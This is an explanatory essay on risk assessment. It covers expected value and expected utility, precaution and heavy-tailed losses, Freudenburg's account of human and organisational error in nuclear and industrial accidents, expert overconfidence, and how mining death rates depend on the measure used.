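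Aven does not think uncertainty alone is enough to define risk. The number of people who die on a country's roads changes little from year to year, so a definition based only on uncertainty would class thousands of predictable deaths as a small risk. The invented mountain road is the extreme case because its total is known in advance, which leaves only the severity and the uncertainty about who the 10 will be.

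Greater variability can raise or lower the risk of harm, depending on the average result. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies Aven and Renn's definition to software that screens job applicants. A common legal benchmark treats a selection process as unfair if it picks any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. In the paper's illustration, if two systems both average 85% on this measure, the more variable one is over 60% more likely to fall below the benchmark. But if both average 75%, the more variable one is less likely to produce an unfair result, because some of its results land above 80%.

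The sociologist Eugene Rosa defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Aven and Renn objected that under this definition people could not call a risk high or low, because an event is not a quantity. After Rosa replied, Aven and Renn (2010), in *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, complained that he had misreported them but acknowledged that his definition was one possible way of looking at risk.

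Their own definition has a similar practical gap. If the city can afford to deal with only one of its hazards, the council needs to rank the road against the tank. The expected value provides a ranking, which neither a set of triplets nor a statement about uncertainty and severity does.

### The case for expected value

Ranking hazards by expected deaths gives every life the same weight, whether a person dies alone on the road or with 99,999 others. If the city has a million inhabitants, all equally exposed to both hazards, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying on the road and the same chance of dying in a tank burst. As far as their own survival goes, no inhabitant has a reason to fear the tank more. If the council spends extra to remove the tank first, the extra money goes toward stopping people from dying together, when it could have prevented more deaths.

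Expected values also predict well when there are many independent hazards. If a government is responsible for a million hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person in a year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 32. A policy that halves the expected toll will almost certainly come close to halving the actual number of deaths. The hazards can be of different kinds, as long as the government applies the same rule to all of them.

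Large, rare hazards average out far more slowly. If 100 cities each have a tank, their expected toll is also 1,000 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is 10,000, and 99 years out of 100 will pass without a death. Reducing the standard deviation to 1% of the expected toll would take about 100 million tank-years. That figure assumes that the tanks fail independently, which they would not if one careless manufacturer had built them all.

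A third defence, which does not rely on repetition, comes from Paté-Cornell, who bases rational choice on a set of axioms from the mathematician John von Neumann. One axiom rules out circular preferences. A mayor with such preferences might rather fix the road than the tank, the tank than the sewers, and the sewers than the road. She would pay a small fee each time to switch from the road to the sewers, then to the tank, then back to the road, and would end up with her original plan and less money. The axioms together imply that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximizing average utility, even in a decision faced only once. But maximizing average utility need not mean minimizing the average number of deaths.

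### Expected deaths and expected utility

*Utility* is a number for how good or bad the person choosing considers an outcome. *Expected utility* is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. If a council thinks 100,000 deaths in one day are worse than 100,000 deaths spread over many years, it can give large disasters more than proportionate weight and still satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

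Suppose the council measures the badness of $n$ deaths in one event as $n^k$. For simplicity, assume the road's 10 deaths each year happen in a single crash. If $k$ is 1, badness is the number of deaths. A higher $k$ gives more weight to large disasters.

| $k$ | Expected badness, road | Expected badness, tank | Tank compared with road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | equal |
| 1.1 | 12.6 | 31.6 | 2.5 times as bad |
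| 1.2 | 15.8 | 100 | 6.3 times as bad |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | 3,162 | 100 times as bad |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that expected utility forbids extra caution about large disasters. Its example compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death with a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. The expected tolls are 0.001 and 0.0005 deaths, so the rule forbids choosing the risk of a single death. As the entry notes, this assumes that deaths count equally and add up. If the badness of $n$ deaths is instead $n^k$, with $k$ at 1.2, the expected badness of the fifty deaths is about 0.0011, slightly more than the 0.001 for the single death, and the rule requires the cautious choice. The criticism therefore applies to minimizing expected deaths, but not to expected utility in general.

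Extra caution means accepting more deaths on average. A council with $k$ at 1.2 would accept a road that killed 46 people every year to be rid of a tank that kills 10 a year on average, a difference of 36 deaths a year. Some people would find that reasonable if it ruled out a catastrophe, while others would object that the council was planning to let more people die.

Data alone can't determine the right $k$. Aven objects to defining risk as expected disutility because the choice of utility function is largely arbitrary and some decision makers won't commit to one. Kaplan and Garrick were also wary of reducing the curves to one "figure of demerit", because averaging loses so much information. They wondered whether it would be better to show people the curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one was worth its extra cost.

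Setting $k$ at 1 is a choice as well. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes the standard model in technological risk analysis as "objectivist expected utility", which combines probabilities understood as real frequencies with a fixed measure of harm. An analyst who multiplies probability by the number of deaths has chosen to treat a disaster as exactly as bad as separate accidents that kill the same number of people.

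### Why size might count separately

Some reasons for fearing the tank more than the road concern harms not counted in the death toll. If a tenth of a city's people die in a night, hospitals lose staff when they most need them, businesses fail, and survivors may leave. The disorder could cause further deaths. An analyst who can foresee these effects can include them in the harm and multiply by probability as before. The prospect of social collapse is therefore a good argument against measuring harm only by immediate deaths, which is itself a disputed choice, but not against multiplying probability by harm.

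Irreversible losses raise a harder problem. After a bad year on the road, the council can put up barriers and see whether they work. A society that has destroyed itself learns nothing from the experience. Suppose a society can take the same gamble every year, with a 99% chance of making itself 50% richer and a 1% chance of ending for good. One gamble multiplies its expected wealth by

$$0.99 \times 1.5 = 1.485$$

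so a society that maximizes expected wealth will accept, and will go on accepting every year. After 500 years its expected wealth is astronomical, and the chance that it still exists is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Repetition made expected value a safe guide to the million small hazards. Here it makes ruin almost certain, because one loss ends the series.

The society could avoid this by maximizing something other than wealth. A common choice is the logarithm of wealth, which gives each additional dollar less weight as people get richer. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the society would then have to refuse any gamble that could end in total ruin, however small the chance of ruin and however large the possible gain.

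### Maximin and strong precaution

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst year on the road kills 10 people and the worst year with the tank kills 100,000, so a council that follows maximin would choose the risk from the road. It would make the same choice if the tank had a 1 in a trillion chance of bursting, or if the road killed 99,999 people every year. Nearly everyone would reject that last choice, including the resident below the dam.

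Maximin is often no help in everyday decisions. A sick woman might die in a crash if she drives to the doctor, or die of her illness if she stays at home. The worst outcome is death either way, so she can't use the rule to choose, even if one death is a thousand times more likely than the other.

Strong precaution is the rule that nobody may do something that might cause a catastrophe until they have shown that it won't. It appeals to the idea that whoever creates a danger should bear the burden of proof. But Kaplan and Garrick's reply to the critics of nuclear power applies here too, because inaction has consequences that need the same analysis. Suppose the tank holds chlorine for purifying the city's water. A burst might kill 100,000 people, but if the council removes the tank, dirty water might start an epidemic. Nobody can prove either option safe, so a council that applied the rule evenly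 would have to reject both.

Philosophers who base ethics on rights face a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it untenable to extend a right not to be killed into a right that nobody raises one's chance of being killed. Every driver would violate the extended right, because she slightly raises that chance for every pedestrian she passes. Kaplan and Garrick write that "considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable". People accept risks for their benefits, and a risk stops being acceptable when the same benefit is available more safely. Aven, who wants analysts to pay more attention to surprises, warned on the University of Stavanger podcast that too much attention to them would make people so cautious that "nothing good would happen".

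These objections defeat rules that ignore probability. They do not defeat precaution on weak evidence, which expected value often supports. The Stanford entry compares two mistakes, acting as if there were a danger when there is none, and acting as if there were none when there is. One should act as if the danger were real whenever

$$P_{\text{missed}} \times L_{\text{missed}} > P_{\text{false alarm}} \times L_{\text{false alarm}}$$

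where each $P$ is the probability of that mistake and each $L$ the loss from it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that an aeroplane's engine has a fatal defect. A needless delay would cost $200,000, and a crash would cost the equivalent of $1 billion. The expected loss from flying is $10 million and from delaying about $198,000, so the aeroplane should stay on the ground, although the engine is probably sound.

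Engineers also protect people against dangers for which they have no probabilities. They commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the greatest load they expect. Where they can, they remove a hazard instead of guarding against it, for example by replacing a flammable material with one that doesn't burn. If the city can purify its water with something less poisonous than chlorine, it can make the worst possible accident less harmful without knowing whether the tank bursts once in 2,000 years or once in 20,000. The council still has to compare costs, but its decision depends much less on the probability of a burst, which is the figure it knows least about.

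### When the average does not exist

The tank had a worst case of 100,000 deaths. For some hazards nobody can say where the worst case lies, and then the expected value itself may break down. Consider a loss, in whatever unit, whose risk curve follows a *power law*:

$$P(\text{loss} > x) = x^{-a} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1$$

The lower $a$ is, the more slowly the probability falls as the losses grow, and the heavier the "tail" of the curve. When $a$ is 2, the chance of a loss above 100 is 1 in 10,000. When $a$ is 1, it is 1 in 100. The expected loss is the area under the curve:

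$$E = 1 + \int_1^\infty x^{-a}\,dx$$

The area is $a/(a-1)$ when $a$ is above 1, but infinite when $a$ is 1 or less. Dividing it into tenfold steps shows why.

| Part of the curve | Area, $a = 2$ | Area, $a = 1$ | Area, $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 13.7 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.009 | 2.3 | 43.2 |
| Whole curve | 2 | no finite total | no finite total |

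When $a$ is 2, each step adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the total approaches 2. When $a$ is 1, every step adds another 2.3, so the total grows without limit. When $a$ is 0.5, each step adds more than the one before. In the last two cases, averaging past losses doesn't help, because eventually a new loss exceeds many of the earlier ones combined and the average jumps.

A disaster can't kill more people than there are, so the expected death toll is always finite. But it may depend heavily on the maximum toll the analyst assumes. With $a$ at 0.5 and one death as the unit, the expected toll is about 62 if losses can't exceed 1,000 and about 179,000 if they can reach 8 billion. Records of ordinary accidents would do little to help choose between those two limits.

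The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that climate change may be a hazard of this kind. Economists usually judge climate policy by weighing its cost against the expected damage it prevents. To do that, they must use limited data to estimate quantities such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. If they knew how widely the possible outcomes were spread, extreme outcomes might be negligible. But they have to estimate the spread too, and it could be much wider than it looks, which puts more probability in the tail of extreme outcomes. Weitzman found that this tail can stay heavy even after people update their estimates on new evidence.

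He combined the heavy tail with the idea that money matters more to people who have less of it. In a simplified version of the argument, a loss of size $x$ cuts people's consumption to $1/x$ of its normal level, and an extra dollar is then worth $x^{\eta}$ times as much to them. The exponent $\eta$ measures their aversion to risk. If $\eta$ is 2, someone whose consumption has halved values an extra dollar four times as highly. With the power law above, the expected value of an extra dollar is

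$$E[x^{\eta}] = \frac{a}{a - \eta} \quad \text{if } a > \eta$$

and infinite otherwise. When $a$ is 1.5 and $\eta$ is 2, the expected loss $x$ is a perfectly ordinary 3, but the expected value of a dollar saved for the catastrophe has no limit. Weitzman called his result the "dismal theorem". It implies that the usual calculation can break down because of disasters so improbable that economists would normally leave them out. The abstract of *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* adds that this uncertainty can easily outweigh discounting, the practice of giving future losses less weight than present ones.

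The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only when heavy tails are combined with strong aversion to risk. In the simplified version, raising $a$ from 1.5 to 3 brings the infinite value down to 3, and the ordinary calculation works again. This limits what Weitzman proved, but it doesn't show that climate change falls outside those conditions, since there are few data on the extreme tail. It is easier to doubt the assumption that a dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, because it implies that people should give up almost everything they have to remove a tiny chance of destitution, which they don't do.

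BSI Economics' *Why should economists pay attention to extreme climate change scenarios?* presents the theorem as a justification for a generalized precautionary principle. But the problem with strong precaution recurs if the alternatives also have heavy tails. An untested scheme to cool the planet, for instance, might cause losses that nobody can put a limit on, and two infinite expected losses can't be ranked by size. The options' risk curves may still be comparable. If a policy halves the probability of every loss above a certain size and changes nothing below it, the new risk curve is never higher than the old one and is lower throughout the tail. The policy reduces the risk, even though the area under both curves is infinite.

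## Human error, organisations and overconfident probabilities

The road and tank examples have exact probabilities because they were invented, but assessors of real hazards have to estimate theirs. Freudenburg's *Perceived risk, real risk*, published in *Science* in 1988, describes a division of labour in which physical and biological scientists assess risk while social scientists concentrate on managing and communicating it. Freudenburg thought this division was unnecessary and could lead to wrong numbers. He argued that social scientists could improve the estimates of probabilities and consequences, find biases that certain assessment procedures create, and explain how the public responds.

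Freudenburg made the case about probabilities at greater length in a September 1991 report for Nevada. The NRC hosts a copy, but the report is not the NRC's. Nevada's nuclear waste office paid for it with a grant from the US Department of Energy, whose estimates he criticises. Nevada was resisting the waste store, so it had an interest in hearing that the official figures were too low.

He thinks people make mistakes both when they assess a technology and when they run it. An assessor who overlooks one of a plant's dangers calculates too low a risk, but the plant is no less safe than before. If the plant's managers grow careless, the danger increases while the calculated risk does not change.

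### Human error, sabotage and accidents nobody listed

Official investigators often name human error as a main cause of an accident. Freudenburg observes that assessors who calculate the risk beforehand tend to mention human error only vaguely. He also distrusts the term, because using it means blaming a worker for what may be a poor match between people and machines.

An operator's chance of making a mistake evidently depends a great deal on the control room. At Three Mile Island, about a hundred alarms went off within minutes of the first fault. The operators silenced as many as they could so they could think, and often had no record afterwards of which alarm had signalled which problem. Two instruments could have shown them what was wrong, but one was on the far side of the control panel and the other was covered by a repair tag on a neighbouring handle. Even after some of the best experts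 in the industry joined them, the plant remained out of control for at least two days.

Some mistakes can be predicted only statistically. Capable, well-trained people get tired and have bad days, and accidents are more common in the five hours after midnight than in the five hours before. Engineers often respond by automating the work and leaving someone to watch the machine. This may make matters worse, because people find it hard to stay alert when nothing happens. The limited research on crews with good records, such as aircraft carrier crews, suggests that most people do better when the work demands their attention, even if it causes some strain.

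Saboteurs are a harder problem for an analyst who assumes that parts fail independently, since a saboteur can choose to disable both pumps. In *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, Freudenburg suggests that the annual risk of terrorist activity at a controversial facility might be well over 1 in 100, rather than below 1 in a million. He does not derive this figure, and it refers to attacks, most of which might do little harm. But even rare successes could matter. Suppose saboteurs attack the invented reactor with its two pumps in 2% of years, and 1 attack in 1,000 knocks out all the cooling. That adds 0.00002 to the yearly frequency of lost cooling, twice the 0.00001 the analyst calculated for independent pump failures.

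Outsiders can also raise a risk without meaning to. At Love Canal, in New York State, the Hooker Chemical Company filled a trench with chemical waste, covered it with clay and handed the site to the local school district for one dollar. Some observers believe that later digging for houses and roads let in water, which carried the chemicals into people's homes. For nuclear waste, the outsiders include future politicians. Freudenburg asks his readers to imagine a senator in 2010 who can either pay for jet-ports in her own state or spend $82.5 billion on cleaning up a distant state to keep a promise someone made in 1990. He thinks such promises may often have less than a 50% chance of being kept.

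There are also accidents that nobody would think of listing. In 1984 a train travelling at an acceptable speed came to a 53-foot gap in the railway bed, which floodwater had cut after a series of beaver dams gave way upstream. In Indiana, a man started his car and a snake under the seat bit him. As he stamped on it, he hit the accelerator, drove into his house, knocked over a can of petrol and set the car and the house on fire.

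An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past ones, and that count includes fires from every cause, even one as unexpected as a snake. An analyst of a rare accident has no such count, so she has to calculate the probability from the causes she can name. Unlisted causes therefore cause the largest errors in estimates that nobody can check against a record.

### How organisations raise the risk

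Freudenburg calls his next group of problems the *organizational amplification of risks*. He means that organisations increase the danger itself, often unintentionally.

**Bad news gets lost on its way up.** Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, technical staff had warned, some of them forcefully, against launching in the cold, which might affect the seals known as O-rings. The people at the top of NASA said afterwards that they had never heard about it. To show how this can happen without a cover-up, Freudenburg supposes a correlation of 0.7 between what an employee knows about an issue and what her supervisor knows. A correlation of 1 would mean that the supervisor's knowledge matches hers perfectly, and 0 that it bears no relation to it. Over two levels of management and over seven, the correlation falls to

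$$0.7^2 = 0.49 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7^7 \approx 0.08$$

The 0.7 is an assumption, and multiplying it is valid only if managers learn about the technology solely from the level below. A manager who reads test reports or talks to the technicians will know more than the calculation implies. Freudenburg adds, however, that organisations pass bad news upward less reliably than other news. An engineer who correctly sees a 30% chance of disaster will, seven times out of ten, seem to have worried about nothing, and her superiors will have paid for a delay.

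When an organisation divides up responsibility, some necessary tasks can end up being nobody's job, which Freudenburg calls the *diffraction of responsibility*. An Air New Zealand sightseeing plane flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. At his briefing, the pilot had received coordinates for a safe route down the middle of McMurdo Sound. The airline's navigation section then entered different coordinates into the aircraft's computer, and these led towards a point behind the mountain. Nobody was responsible for telling the pilot about the change or comparing his chart with the computer. In the diffuse light under the clouds, the white slope looked like level ice. An analyst who estimated how often each employee would fail to do his job could have missed this accident, because the missing checks were not part of anyone's job.

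**Managers save money on safety.** Freudenburg remarks that companies aim to produce energy while protecting the environment, and hardly ever treat environmental protection as the main goal. When money is short, they protect production. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a well-charted reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Journalists found that the Coast Guard had cut its local radar staff from 60 to 36 and reduced the radar's power. Alyeska, the oil consortium that runs the pipeline, had disbanded its emergency team, and the barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was in dry dock.

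Employees may take risks for similar reasons without being ordered to. The sociologist Carol Heimer suggested that workers who cut corners are mostly trying to keep their jobs. They see managers complain far more often about people who do too little for the firm than about people who do too much.

**Vigilance fades after years without an accident.** Over more than a decade, more than 8,000 tankers had used the port without a catastrophe. On the night of the spill, the captain had retired to his quarters, a third mate was in charge, and the Coast Guard was not watching the radar it still had. Freudenburg suspects that the good record helped to cause the accident. He proposes that organisations tend to keep cutting safety spending until an accident shows that they have cut too much. When they prevent an accident, they never learn that it would have happened.

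The record was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed. If each tanker's visit had a 1 in 2,700 chance of ending in catastrophe, 8,000 visits in a row would still have about a 5% chance of all being safe. With some 670 tankers a year, that rate would mean a catastrophe about every four years. If the crews and the Coast Guard were gradually becoming less careful, the average over the whole period also made the latest voyages look safer than they were.

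Organisations can also make the consequences worse. Five emergency plans covered the Alaskan spill, and all five assumed that the equipment would be ready and that companies and agencies would cooperate almost immediately. Instead, the organisations blamed one another, and nearly the only effective response in the first days came from local fishermen, who found floating barriers in Norway and used them to protect fish hatcheries. An assessor who relied on the plans would have underestimated the damage.

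Money also affects which errors assessors correct. An oil company can afford to hire scientists to find errors that overstate a risk, but few citizens' groups can afford to hire anyone to find errors that understate it. Even if assessors make both kinds equally often, more of the errors that understate risk will remain uncorrected.

In the terms of a fault tree, an organisation is a common cause. Suppose the owners of the invented reactor cut their maintenance staff, so that technicians leave each pump switched off 6 times in 1,000 instead of 3, and the shared maintenance error becomes three times as likely. Each pump on its own now fails 13 times in 1,000, and the plant loses its cooling

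$$0.1 \times (0.013^2 + 0.003) \approx 0.00032$$

times a year, nearly three times as often as before. No pump or valve has changed, and the analyst's report, which may be several years old, still gives the earlier figure.

It is much harder to tell how large these effects are in practice. Nearly all of Freudenburg's cases are accidents, and accident investigators usually find ignored warnings and trimmed budgets, but these may be just as common in organisations that never have an accident. Freudenburg says that even dramatic examples cannot show whether a broader problem exists. He also reports that organisations differ greatly in how seriously they take safety. The cases are good evidence that the mechanisms are real, and therefore that it is a mistake to leave them out, but they don't give an analyst a figure for the size of the effects.

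### How often experts are surprised

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated engineer gives many ranges and says she is 90% sure of each, about nine in ten will contain the true value. *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) reports from a review of such experiments that the most common error is overconfidence. People's best guesses are too far from the truth, and the ranges they give around them are too narrow. In studies that Freudenburg cites, the true value fell outside ranges people were 98% sure of 20% to 40% of the time, rather than the expected 2%.

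Physicists have also underestimated the errors in their measurements of the speed of light. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff collected 27 published results from 1875 to 1958 that included an estimate of uncertainty, and compared them with the value accepted in 1984. If the stated uncertainties had been right, errors as large as the actual ones would have occurred by chance less than once in 2,000 times. Although the measurements improved over the decades, the physicists' estimates of their remaining error did not improve to match.

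Some of Freudenburg's other evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from a single question. At four talks, he asked roughly 700 people, most of them with advanced degrees, how much more dangerous per mile it is to drive at 3 a.m. on Sunday than at noon the same day. They had to give an upper limit that they were 90% sure was high enough. The best available estimate is that driving at 3 a.m. is over 100 times as dangerous, and only 34 people, about 5%, gave a limit of 100 or more. He concludes that their 90% ranges deserved about 5% confidence. But he would have needed many questions to measure their calibration, because even people who are right about nine questions in ten can nearly all miss the same one if its answer is surprising.

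The same objection applies to a test in which well-known engineers gave ranges, each with 50% confidence, for the height at which an embankment would make the clay beneath it fail. None of the ranges contained the true height, but they were all for the same embankment.

Overconfidence can also make a danger look larger than it is. In another study, physicians gave a group of patients an 85% chance of having pneumonia, but fewer than 20% of them had it.

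According to Cole and Withey, studies of whether training, intelligence and knowledge of the subject improve calibration often contradict one another, though professional weather forecasters tend to be better calibrated than most people. Forecasters, like the people who set racing odds, soon find out whether they were right, while an expert on reactor core melts may never see one during their career.

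### The Reactor Safety Study against experience

The Reactor Safety Study gave ranges for its probabilities, so one can in principle check its calibration against operating records. Freudenburg and Pastor report that in a comparison with operating experience, every value fell outside the study's 90% confidence band. They quote this from a 1990 work by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, and do not say how many values she meant, who made the comparison, or how.

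If the bands were sound, each value would have a 1 in 10 chance of falling outside its band. Three independent values would all do so 1 time in 1,000, and seven would do so 1 time in 10 million. But one team produced all the bands with the same methods, so a single mistake could have made several of them wrong. A reader would also need to know whether someone chose the systems with the worst records. The quotation does not show that the reactors did worse than predicted, since a value can fall outside a band on the safe side. It can also apply only to failures common enough to leave a record, which excludes the large disasters people feared most.

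Experts on the other side conceded less. A 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, cites EPRI's conclusion that the study may have understated its uncertainty, but had not necessarily "greatly understated" it, as the Lewis panel claimed. So even the industry's own institute accepted that the ranges might be too narrow. Together with the Lewis panel's criticism, this is good support for calling the study overconfident. The claim that every tested value fell outside its uncertainty band, as Freudenburg and Pastor report it, is too poorly documented to be strong evidence.

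The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, also tested analysts' results against each other by comparing the published assessments of plants with the same design. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas are twins, yet some events were supposedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Some of that gap could be real, because different people run the two plants and Freudenburg would expect that to matter. But different assumptions by the two teams of analysts would more easily explain a difference that large for the same event at the same kind of reactor. The group also pointed out that Indian Point 3 in New York appears over 25% more likely to have an accident than its neighbour Indian Point 2, but that difference means little when such figures may be off by a factor of five.

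### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An analyst might hope that her mistakes will cancel out, with an overlooked danger here and an overlooked safeguard there. Freudenburg shows with a simple sum why they may not. Suppose a technology has a calculated risk of failure of 1 in a million, and this is right in 80% of the circumstances in which it operates. In another 10% an overlooked flaw raises the risk to 1 in 1,000, and in the last 10% an overlooked safeguard lowers it to 1 in a billion. The true risk is

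$$0.1 \times 10^{-3} + 0.8 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.0001$$

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. The flaw accounts for over 99% of it. The safeguard makes almost no difference, because it can remove at most the 1 in a million that was there to begin with.

This holds only if the flaw and the safeguard apply in different circumstances. An overlooked safeguard that made the technology a hundred times safer everywhere, including where the flaw operates, would bring the risk back to about 1 in a million. Mistakes can cancel out when they multiply the same risk, but not when one of them adds a separate way for a disaster to happen.

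The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and their colleague Anders Sandberg made a related point with a general formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the analysis is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

An analyst who reports a risk of 1 in a million is reporting $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of disaster *if her analysis is sound*. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then

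$$P(X) = 0.000001 \times 0.95 + 0.001 \times 0.05 \approx 0.000051$$

which is about 51 times the calculated figure. The result varies widely with the two added numbers.

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total, compared with the calculated 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 51 times |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 times |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 6 times |
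| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 times |

Calculating a lower risk barely reduces the total. If the analyst in the first row recalculates and gets 1 in a billion, the total only falls from 0.000051 to 0.00005, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that she is wrong. The contractor the AEC hired in the 1960s calculated risks as low as 1 in 10,000 trillion a year. If a flawed analysis would leave a risk of 1 in 1,000, he would have had to make errors in fewer than 1 in 10 trillion analyses to justify that figure.

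Larger probabilities are much less vulnerable to this objection. If the calculated risk is 1 in 100 and there is a 5% chance that the analysis is flawed, the total cannot exceed about 6 in 100, even if disaster is certain whenever the analysis is flawed. The objection is therefore serious for nuclear accidents but hardly matters for road deaths.

Analysts have to estimate the two extra numbers separately. They can estimate the chance of a flaw from how often outside reviewers find serious errors in similar analyses, and the risk given a flaw from how often roughly similar technologies have failed, but both estimates will be crude. A technology can also be safe even if the analysis of it is flawed, as the last row shows. The calculation is a reason to have independent teams check the work, which lowers $P(\text{not } A)$, but it does not justify multiplying every official figure by 51.

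### What the analysts can answer

After the 1970s, analysts developed *human-reliability methods* to account for human error. These methods give each task a probability that someone will get it wrong. Researchers working for the NRC compared estimates from one such method, ASEP, with the results of examinations in which reactor operators dealt with simulated emergencies. The operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1.1%. That is enough data to put the failure rate in those examinations between roughly 0.8% and 1.5%.

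The researchers warned that they could draw no direct conclusions about real accidents. Operators in an examination know that something is about to go wrong, which the crew at Three Mile Island did not. The method also deals with individuals carrying out set tasks, so it largely answers the complaint that assessors leave operators out but does little to account for managers who cut the maintenance budget or never hear bad news. Paté-Cornell's approach of tracing failures back to managers' decisions could bring some of these influences into the calculation, but for nuclear waste it would have to cover decisions by future generations of managers.

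Operating records are a stronger answer, where there are enough of them. An analyst can treat her initial estimate as if it were a record of $a$ failures in $T_0$ years. When she then observes $k$ failures in $T$ further years, her new estimate is

$$\frac{a + k}{T_0 + T}$$

The same rule applies to demands on a valve. Suppose she thinks the valve sticks 3 times in 1,000 and gives that estimate the weight of 1,000 demands. If it then sticks 60 times in 10,000, her estimate becomes 63 in 11,000, or 5.7 in 1,000. This is close to the observed rate of 6 in 1,000, so little of her original error remains.

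Shared failures are harder to see, but better testing can reveal them. In the invented plant, one maintenance error in 1,000 disabled both pumps, and testing the pumps separately would hardly reveal it. If 100 such plants tested both pumps together every month, they would find a double failure about once a year. Without those tests, they might not discover one for 90 years, when a reactor lost its cooling.

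For a core melt, the answer depends on how confident the analyst was at the start. Suppose two analysts accept the Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000 a year. One gives it the weight of a record of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The other is much less sure and gives it the weight of only 0.05 melts in 1,000 reactor-years. Both then observe 1,000 more reactor-years.

| | Initial estimate | After no melts | After one melt |
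|---|---|---|---|
| Confident analyst | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Unsure analyst | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

The unsure analyst raises her estimate more than tenfold after one meltdown, while the confident one doubles hers. So overconfidence makes the original range too narrow and also makes the analyst slow to learn from an accident.

Freudenburg worries that very low probabilities cannot be refuted, because an analyst can always answer that unlikely events do happen. His worry is justified when no incident has occurred yet, because a record with no incidents is compatible with very different rates. But it goes too far in his example of incidents that analysts expected once in a million reactor-years and that occurred twice in one year. If that estimate were right, a fleet of 100 reactors would have two such incidents in the same year about once in 200 million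 years, so anyone who still believed it would be ignoring the evidence.

When records are insufficient, analysts have to ask experts. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Perceived risk*, call subjective judgement a major component of any risk assessment. According to an Idaho National Laboratory guideline, NRC programmes relied on experts' opinions about failure rates and human error when they lacked enough operating data, and used to collect these opinions informally. The guideline was meant to replace this with a documented procedure. Xing and Morrow later wrote guidance for NRC staff on consulting experts, after testing a draft in three pilot projects. The NRC says the approach is designed to reduce cognitive and social biases.

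Such methods can combine experts' judgements with operating experience, as Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008) did in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* to estimate how often breaks of different sizes would occur in reactor cooling systems. A procedure designed to make experts better calibrated may not do so. Analysts can test this by asking the experts other questions from their field whose answers are already known, but an expert who is well calibrated on questions about pumps may still be overconfident about an accident that has never happened.

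The analysts' remaining answer is that they now state their uncertainty. Giving a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is certainly more honest than giving a bare 1 in 10,000, and it helps with false precision. But overconfident people also give overconfident ranges. And a range usually allows for doubt about the numbers that went into the tree, such as the failure rate of a valve, while assuming that the tree is right. In the formula's terms, the range describes the analyst's uncertainty about $P(X \mid A)$. If she has left out a way for the plant to fail, or the owners start cutting its maintenance staff the following year, the true risk may lie outside the range however carefully she worked it out.

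## Who decides what counts as harm, and whether risk can be objective

Even if an analyst got every probability right, people could still dispute her result, because somebody has to decide which harms to count and how to measure them.

### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

In *The Risk Game*, the psychologist Paul Slovic borrows an example from the risk analysts Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much less risky measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly riskier measured by accidental deaths per employee.

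The National Mining Association (2024) counts 643 deaths in coal mining in 1950 and 260 in 1970, a fall of 60%. Deaths per ton would have fallen even if coal production had halved over that period. Calculating the risk to each miner also requires the size of the workforce, which the US mine-safety agency, MSHA, reports in *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*.

| Year | Miners | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
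|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 283,705 | 396 | 1.40 |
| 1957 | 254,725 | 478 | 1.88 |
| 1959 | 203,597 | 293 | 1.44 |
| 1962 | 161,286 | 289 | 1.79 |

Between 1954 and 1962 the number of deaths fell by 27%, but the number of miners fell by 43%, so a miner's chance of dying at work rose by 28%. The trend also depends on the starting year. Between 1957, a bad year, and 1962, the risk per miner fell slightly.

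The two measures can move in opposite directions because

$$\frac{\text{deaths}}{\text{miners}} = \frac{\text{deaths}}{\text{tons}} \times \frac{\text{tons}}{\text{miners}}$$

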